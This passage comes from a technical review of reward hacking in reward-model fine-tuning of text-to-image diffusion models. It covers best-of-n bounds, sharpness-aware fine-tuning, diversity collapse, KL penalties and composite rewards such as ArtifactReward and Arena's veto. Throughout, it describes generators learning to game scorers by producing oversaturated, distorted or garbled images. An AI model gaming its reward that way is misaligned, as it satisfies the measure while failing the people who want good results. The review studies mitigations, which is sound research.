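Best-of-n selection can also favor images that the scorer wrongly rates highly, but only from those the original generator makes. If the generator produces a certain kind of image with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among n candidates is at most $np$. An image type with a probability of one in a million can therefore make up at most 64 in a million of the images chosen by best-of-64.

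Selection also has a limited effect on the distribution of images as a whole, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's images that score below a given image. For ordinary samples, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so if no scores are tied the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

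This is about 3.2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound and can be much too high if the generator repeats itself. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however many candidates the user draws. Their proof covers a finite number of possible outputs. Mroueh (2024) extended the result to continuous outputs such as images in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

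Mroueh also proved that the average score can rise only in proportion to the square root of the divergence, provided that extreme scores are sufficiently rare. The same argument applies to the scorer's error. If the error is normally distributed across the original generator's images with standard deviation $s$, selection can raise its average by at most

$$s\sqrt{2\times3.17}\approx2.5\,s.$$

A scorer with small errors on ordinary images therefore stays reasonably accurate under best-of-64 selection, no matter how steep those errors are. Under gradient training, the generator can keep diverging from the original with each update, without limit, and small errors with steep slopes can affect every update. Policy-gradient training can also drift without limit, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found reward hacking there.

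### Training on a flattened score

If steep errors are part of the problem, a smoother scorer should help. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose a way to get smoother gradients from an existing scorer without retraining it. They define *sharpness* as the average drop in the score under the worst small change to an image:

$$S_1=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[r(y)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho}r(y+\delta)\Big].$$

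Here $\rho$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. If the score is close to linear over that distance, the worst change is a step straight down the gradient, and $S_1$ is about $\rho$ times the gradient's length.

Their method, RSA-FT, trains the generator to raise this worst nearby score instead of the score itself. Finding the exact minimum would be expensive, so RSA-FT takes one step down from the generated image,

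$$y'=y-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(y)}{\lVert\nabla r(y)\rVert},$$

and uses the gradient at $y'$. It makes a similar change to the generator's weights, moving them slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and calculates the gradient there. It then applies the resulting update to the original weights. This requires additional gradient calculations for every update but no change to the scorer.

A single step may miss very fine ripples. In the example with the error $0.01\sin(1000x)$, the exact minimum within a distance of 0.01 never slopes the wrong way. The one-step version lands at another point on the ripples, and its gradient still points the wrong way 47% of the time. Even so, Kim and Sim found that sharpness correlated better with image quality when they calculated it with one step than with more.

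One experiment tested whether sharpness is related to reward hacking by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracking sharpness and quality. The correlation between the two was −0.80 when PickScore measured quality and −0.67 when ImageReward did. No people judged the images, and PickScore shares HPSv2's backbone, so it may share some of its errors. Because the measurements were taken during training, sharpness and quality could both have changed with the number of updates without one affecting the other.

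### RSA-FT's gains and their interpretation

Kim and Sim added flattening to four gradient methods. Besides DRaFT-LV and ReFL, they used AlignProp, which backpropagates through a random number of steps, and DRTune, which trains on a tenth of the denoising steps, evenly spaced. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2. Before training, the model scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and −0.069 on ImageReward.

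| Method | HPSv2.1, ordinary | HPSv2.1, flattened | ImageReward, ordinary | ImageReward, flattened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 0.126 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 0.032 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 0.842 | 0.903 |

(Kim and Sim's main results give a different ImageReward score for two of the flattened runs, 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune. The table uses the figures from their more detailed comparison. Their text also gives 0.903 for DRTune, so 1.452 is probably an error.)

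Flattening raised both scores in every case. In most cases, flattening only the image or only the weights also helped, but doing both worked best. Gains were smaller on newer generators. With FLUX.1-dev and DRTune, for example, HPSv2.1 rose from 29.99 to 30.25 and ImageReward from 0.926 to 0.961.

It is less clear that flattening reduced reward hacking. The HPSv2.1 score rose with flattening, but it should have fallen if ordinary training had raised it mainly by exploiting errors that flattening removed. ImageReward rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 for each point of HPSv2.1 gained over the untrained generator, both with and without flattening. RSA-FT may therefore mainly have helped the generator improve faster, with much the same balance between the two scores. AlignProp's large gain also started from a run that had barely improved. Comparing images at equal HPSv2.1 scores would test more directly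 whether flattening reduced reward hacking.

Kim and Sim ran a human study with 17 annotators. They consider it supporting evidence but too small for definitive conclusions.

Flattening does not reliably keep the generator close to the original either. Kim and Sim used FID to measure the distance between the original and trained generators' images. Adding flattening lowered it from 76.4 to 48.7 with ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 with DRTune.

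Evidence from language models on related methods is mixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a link between how flat an optimum is and how accurate the reward model is there, and reports better results from penalizing large gradients than from a KL penalty. But in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), such methods only delayed reward hacking. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training, 0.39 with a gradient penalty and 0.44 with sharpness-aware training, which flattens the score with respect to the weights. After two passes, it was zero for all three.

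### Why a perfect scorer can still cause collapse

Clark and colleagues attributed the near-identical images to flaws in the scorers. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues proved in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) that the usual training objective leads to collapse even without such flaws.

For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the generator's distribution of images, and suppose the scorer gives exactly the true value $v(y)$. Training tries to maximize the average score, which cannot exceed the highest score of any single image:

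$$\int p(y)\,v(y)\,dy\le\max_y v(y).$$

The two sides are equal only if every image the generator makes has the highest possible score. If one image is best, the optimal generator produces that image every time. For example, if two excellent images score 9.0 and 9.1, producing each half the time averages 9.05, so the objective is higher when the generator always produces the second, even if people would hardly notice the difference. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, and so is producing only one of them.

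Jena and colleagues call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but with a perfect scorer, the one remaining image would be excellent. The generator loses variety, which a score for one image at a time cannot measure. The proof explains why images for the same prompt become alike, but not why they become oversaturated or distorted. It also assumes a generator that can produce any distribution and describes its optimum, which real training may never reach. In practice, Jena and colleagues saw severe loss of variety even when they trained only LoRA matrices.

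The proof also explains why Clark and colleagues couldn't prevent collapse with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the scorer. The images became alike even at a dropout rate of 95%. Averaging over all the random choices gives another fixed score for each image, so the same argument applies. They also tried rewarding differences between images generated together, which changes the objective itself. This increased variety, but the images became overly stylized and their aesthetic scores fell.

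### Remedies for scorer error and collapse

Errors in the scorer and collapse under the objective need different remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on scorer error | Effect on collapse |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits how far training can exploit it | Gives the optimal generator a reason to keep variety |
| Early stopping | Leaves less time to exploit it | Delays it |
| LoRA scaling | Undoes part of the damage | Restores part of the variety |
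| Flattening | Can reduce steep, local errors | Leaves the cause in place |

A KL penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the divergence between the trained and original generators from the average score. Lee and colleagues use this objective to relate many training methods to one another. Its optimal distribution is

$$p^*(y)\propto p_{\text{original}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(v(y)/\lambda\big)\,\exp\!\big(e(y)/\lambda\big).$$

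Every image that the original generator could make keeps some probability, so the optimal generator no longer collapses to a single image. But scorer error still distorts the probabilities. With $\lambda=0.5$, overrating an image by 1 point makes it $e^2\approx7.4$ times as probable, relative to the others, as it would be with the correct score. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this effect but also reduces the benefit from correct judgments. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise reports that the penalty slows the rise in the score by pulling the generator back towards the original.

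The right strength $\lambda$ is hard to find. Jena and colleagues got good images from Stable Diffusion XL at $\lambda=10$, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1 when trained on PickScore. Each attempt took 32 GPU-hours.

Early stopping requires no extra training, but it does require a measure of quality other than the score being optimized. *DiT-Air* (2025) used a method similar to DRaFT to train its generator for higher HPSv2 scores, using the 2,000 prompts on which the generator scored lowest. Training was stopped early because HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images. The paper reports that the final generator had fewer structural defects and followed prompts better.

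LoRA scaling multiplies the trained matrices by a number below 1, which moves the generator part of the way back towards the original. A developer can choose the number after training. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, used PickScore to check for overfitting, and found that LoRA scaling worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. When Jena and colleagues compared scores with the variety of the images, LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty after training on PickScore, but the penalty did better after training on HPSv2.

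Flattening can address only errors that change over short distances. A steady bias toward saturated colors is a smooth error, so a flattened scorer would still reward more saturation. The flattened score also still depends on only one image, so by Jena and colleagues' proof, maximizing it without a penalty still leads to collapse.

Jena and colleagues propose a different remedy that changes only how the trained generator is used. They argue that KL penalties and LoRA scaling restrict all denoising steps alike, although early steps determine which of many possible images emerges and later ones add detail. Their *Annealed Importance Guidance* combines the predictions of the two generators at each step:

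$$f_t=\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{original}}+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_{\text{trained}}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end, so the original generator controls the early steps, which preserves variety, and the trained one controls the details. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the resulting sets of images to DRaFT's for both variety and quality, and the images followed the prompts about as well. The method is less useful when the original generator gets the number or position of objects wrong, because the early steps largely determine the composition.

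## Training on the same scorers without their gradients

Training against a scorer can fail because the scorer rates bad images highly, or because its gradient points the wrong way even where its scores are nearly right. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest found that their ReFL and DRaFT runs produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. They hypothesized that both methods are more prone to reward hacking because they use the scorer's gradient directly. Policy-gradient training can test this hypothesis because it uses only the scores.

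### How values alone can mislead training

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define reward hacking without mentioning gradients. They call a score unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. They prove that when training can reach any behavior, a score that isn't equivalent to the true reward is unhackable only if the score or the true reward is constant.

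Even without using the scorer's gradient, training on a scorer with perfect preference accuracy can make a generator worse. Suppose a prompt has three possible images, with true values of 0, 6 and 10 and scores of 0, 4 and 10. The scorer ranks every pair correctly. A generator that always makes the middle image has an average value of 6 and an average score of 4. If it instead makes the worst and best images half the time each, its average score rises to 5 while its average value falls to 5.

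Avoiding the gradient may still remove some errors. Lee and colleagues show that policy-gradient methods also estimate a slope, but from score values. In simplified form, if $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $s$ is its size,

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[r(x+s\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]=\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[r(x+s\epsilon)\big].$$

The left side needs only the scores of randomly altered images, and the right side is the slope of the score after averaging over those alterations. In the earlier example, with a true value $x$ and a scorer error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$, the score's slope swings between −9 and 11. Averaging over noise of size 0.003 keeps the slope between about 0.89 and 1.11. However, it would not remove a steady bias towards saturated colors. Policy-gradient training should therefore be less affected by steep, local errors but remain vulnerable to broad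 ones. Lee and colleagues improved methods of both kinds and report that neither improvement eliminates reward hacking.

### Four rewards and their effects on other measures

Su and colleagues' run had already shown that training on score values can make a generator worse at following prompts. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues studied such failures more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a generator that produces images as sequences of discrete tokens instead of by denoising, with four different rewards:

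- HPSv2, which they call HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Hong and colleagues used the same prompts for every run and planned each run for about 3,000 steps. They tracked eight measures during each run, including PickScore, VQAScore and the LAION aesthetic score.

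Each single reward mostly improved its own kind of measure. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of objects and prompt match. Training on the detector or ORM did the reverse. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The HPS run's measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so the published curves stop there. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains.

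Training on HPS made the images vivid and oversaturated, while training on the detector or ORM led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. All four runs also produced distorted or duplicated objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

### ArtifactReward and the test for distorted objects

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images to test whether existing scorers penalize these faults. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had labeled one as clean and the other as visibly faulty. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the clean image. A tie counts as half a point toward accuracy.

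| Scorer | Clean image | Tie | Faulty image | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS did no better than chance. The detector and ORM have similar accuracies but fail differently. When the detector gave the two images in a pair different scores, it scored the clean one higher 78% of the time, but it usually gave them the same score, so it puts little pressure on the generator to avoid faults. HPS often scores the faulty image higher, which rewards the generator for producing faults.

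ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' remedy, scores an image by the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic faults. They tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labeled images, without retraining the VLM. An automatic procedure collects the VLM's mistakes, uses a language model to diagnose and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. The question began as a single line about unrealistic artifacts. The final version lists problems such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so the 80% may be somewhat too high.

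They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. GPT-4o rated the images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. The table includes runs with the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
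| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It slightly raised aesthetics in the detector runs but lowered aesthetics in the HPS runs, a drop Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color.

The ratings give clearer evidence of reward hacking for the larger 7B generator than for the small one. HPS training raised the 7B model's rating for aesthetics but lowered its rating for realism, and its rating for consistency with the prompt fell from 0.434 to 0.416. The small generator's ratings for realism and aesthetics both improved, despite the visible distortions. However, all the ratings come from models, and Hong and colleagues report no human comparison of the trained generators.

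### Loss of variety

Value-only training also makes images for the same prompt more alike. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. It generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts and measured the average squared distance between them with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of visual similarity. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distance fell from 0.748 to 0.380 after training on PickScore and to 0.425 after training on HPSv2. Adding a KL penalty raised these distances only to 0.415 and 0.434.

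Jena and colleagues' proof already explains why maximizing the average score favors a single image, whichever training method is used. Liu and colleagues add an explanation of why the KL penalty helps so little in practice. For a generator $\pi_\theta$, original generator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,\Big(r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)\right].$$

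The average covers only images that the current generator makes. If the generator produces a composition 1% of the time, about 79% of groups of 24 images will not include it. As the composition becomes rarer, there are fewer chances during training to detect that the original generator made it more often.

Their method, DRIFT, counters this in three ways. It trains on a cluster of similar samples from a larger pool, which removes images with extreme scores. It also adds noise to the prompt's representation and rewards each image for differing from the others in its group. With PickScore, DRIFT kept the distance at 0.570 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reached a higher score than ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues cap the variety bonus because it can itself lead to reward hacking, since a noisy, poor image may be far from all the others.

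They also claim to prove that the bonus leaves the best possible generator unchanged. The proof writes the bonus as a sum of changes in variety from one denoising step to the next. These changes cancel except for a term that depends on the variety of the finished images. The standard result requires this term to be the same for every outcome, but here it is not. The bonus can therefore change which generator is best, and that may be why it helps.

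### Combining scorers

A natural response to hacking is to train on several scorers with different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that policy-gradient training on ImageReward alone raised that score from 0.273 to 0.783, but also raised skin-tone imbalance among generated people from 0.567 to 0.659, where zero means all skin-tone categories are equally common. When they trained jointly on ImageReward, an object detector and skin-tone balance, the imbalance fell to 0.499 and ImageReward still reached 0.701. The detection score rose from 0.098 to 0.182, compared with 0.226 when they trained on detection alone.

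*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* also recommends using several rewards, after training on GenEval alone produced simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. But a combination can penalize only faults that at least one of its scorers detects. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, HPS and the detector both recognized distorted objects poorly, and training on both still produced distorted objects.

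### Arena votes with checks on content

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by Ban, Hsu and colleagues at Arena, builds a combined reward around the scorer trained on about 5 million votes. The scorer is a fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B with a head that outputs one number. During its training, the team slightly altered each image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and added faint pixel noise. This should make the scorer rely less on low-level image statistics, but they don't test how much it helps. Reward hacking still occurred when they trained a generator on the scorer alone.

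They add three kinds of checks, all answered by another copy of Qwen3.6-27B:

- *Requested content:* a checklist with an average of 18 questions per prompt asks whether the objects, attributes and relations in the prompt are present. If an object is missing, questions about its attributes count as failures too.
- *Unwanted content:* further questions ask about additions that the prompt rules out or doesn't call for. They affect the reward only when the prompt leaves little creative freedom, as with a logo on a plain background.
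- *Observed hacks:* after auditing 205 failures from an earlier run, the team added detectors for garbled text and for photorealism in response to prompts for another style. The style detector compares the new image with one from the original generator.

Each of the first two checks gives the share of questions answered "yes". The team rescales these scores and the preference score to the same mean and spread, then adds them with equal weights.

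The hack detectors work as a veto. If $z$ is the rescaled preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise, the new preference score is

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0).$$

If an image has garbled text, a preference score of 1.5 is reduced to 0, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. Passing a detector never adds to the score, so the detectors don't become new targets for the generator to exploit.

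The team trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT, which uses only score values. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which two VLM judges preferred the trained generator's images to the original's. Each added check builds on the row above it.

| Training reward | Arena scorer, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena scorer, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Preference score only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
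| + requested content | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| + unwanted content | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| + veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Training needs both the preference score and the checklist of requested content. Training only on the checklist gave a win rate of 36.6% with the Gemini judge, and training only on preference steadily reduced faithfulness to the prompt. Adding the checklist to the Arena scorer raised the win rate to 58.9%.

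The veto did not improve the overall result by itself. It helped mainly after averaging, because the generators trained with and without it often failed on different prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, the generator trained with the veto clearly lost to the original on 234 and the one trained without it on 204, but both lost on only 92. How the detectors entered the reward mattered much more. When the team added their verdicts as an ordinary reward instead of a veto, Gemini's win rate dropped from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena scorer and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

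Training the scorer on more votes also raised the win rate, but with diminishing returns. With checks for requested and unwanted content, the win rate was 53.7% for a scorer trained on 10,000 pairs, 60.7% for one trained on 100,000, and 64.2% for the full scorer.

Gemini gave generators trained with the Arena scorer higher win rates against the original generator than those trained with PickScore, but GPT-5.4 usually did the opposite. The judges didn't compare the trained generators with each other. The results don't show that the Arena scorer's millions of recent votes make a better training signal than PickScore's much smaller dataset from 2023.

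These win rates are probably a little high, because the team picked the best of five checkpoints using Gemini's judgments on the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 other prompts, the averaged generator won 60.1% of comparisons and the preference-only generator won 52.7%.

Human votes on the Arena leaderboard provide a stronger test. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4, trained with the preference score, both content checks and a reward for accurate text, rose from 1,204 to 1,224. When it was trained with only the Arena scorer and the text reward, Gemini preferred it to the original in just 26.6% of comparisons. The human votes show that the full recipe improved the images, although the votes come from the same website as the scorer's training data. The team reports no human votes on generators trained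 with a preference score alone.

### Comparisons at equal scores

To isolate the gradient's effect, researchers would have to compare training with and without it at the same score, because a run that reaches a higher score may have exploited the scorer more just by optimizing further. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, ReFL's score of 1.29 was far above the policy-gradient model's 0.845, so that comparison provides little evidence about the gradient's effect.

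Zhang and colleagues' comparison with DRaFT comes closer. DRaFT reached 0.818 on prompts from the same collection as the training data, and raters still preferred the policy-gradient model's images. But the policy-gradient run also used the pretraining loss on real images, which guards against grainy results and is not part of standard DRaFT. DRaFT also needed so much memory that they had to train it with a much smaller batch. On PartiPrompts, which supplied a quarter of the prompts in the human study, DRaFT scored lower than the policy-gradient model, 0.632 to 0.731.

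Liu and colleagues compared methods whose scores were closer, but apart from score they measured only variety. They tested GRPO with a KL penalty against Nabla-GFlowNet, which uses the scorer's gradient and also keeps the generator close to the original. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Scorer and method | Score | DreamSim distance |
|---|---:|---:|
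| PickScore, GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| PickScore, Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.557 | 0.419 |
| HPSv2, GRPO with KL penalty | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| HPSv2, Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.597 | 0.457 |

At these scores, the gradient method preserved at least as much variety as training without gradients. This is evidence that gradient access does not cause the loss of variety, although people did not judge the images' quality.

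Value-only methods can also produce different images at the same score. *GDRO* (2026) compares GDRO with Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, on rewards for readable text and for GenEval's object checks, neither of which has a gradient. In its examples, Flow-GRPO made text larger and bolder while dropping other requested elements, or reduced scenes to flat drawings on plain backgrounds. GDRO's images kept more detail at the same reward. A KL penalty may make less difference. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking at comparable rewards. *GARDO* (2025), however, reports that the penalty prevents the worst hacking but slows training and reduces exploration.

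Short runs do not always lead to hacking. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) raised the average PickScore of the generator FUDOKI from 20.87 to 23.00 without a KL penalty. HPSv3, ImageReward and three other automated scores also rose, although errors shared by the scorers could hide some damage.

These experiments show that reward hacking can occur without access to the scorer's gradient. Generators trained only on the values of HPSv2, PickScore or the Arena scorer still learned to exploit them. Using the gradient can change how quickly this happens and which faults appear. ReFL and DRaFT produced high-frequency noise, while the value-only runs more often produced saturated colors, distorted objects or garbled text, but the runs also used different generators. None of these studies trained the same generator with and without the scorer's gradient, under the same safeguards, and had people compare the images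 at equal score gains. It is therefore still unknown whether using the gradient makes hacking worse at a given score.
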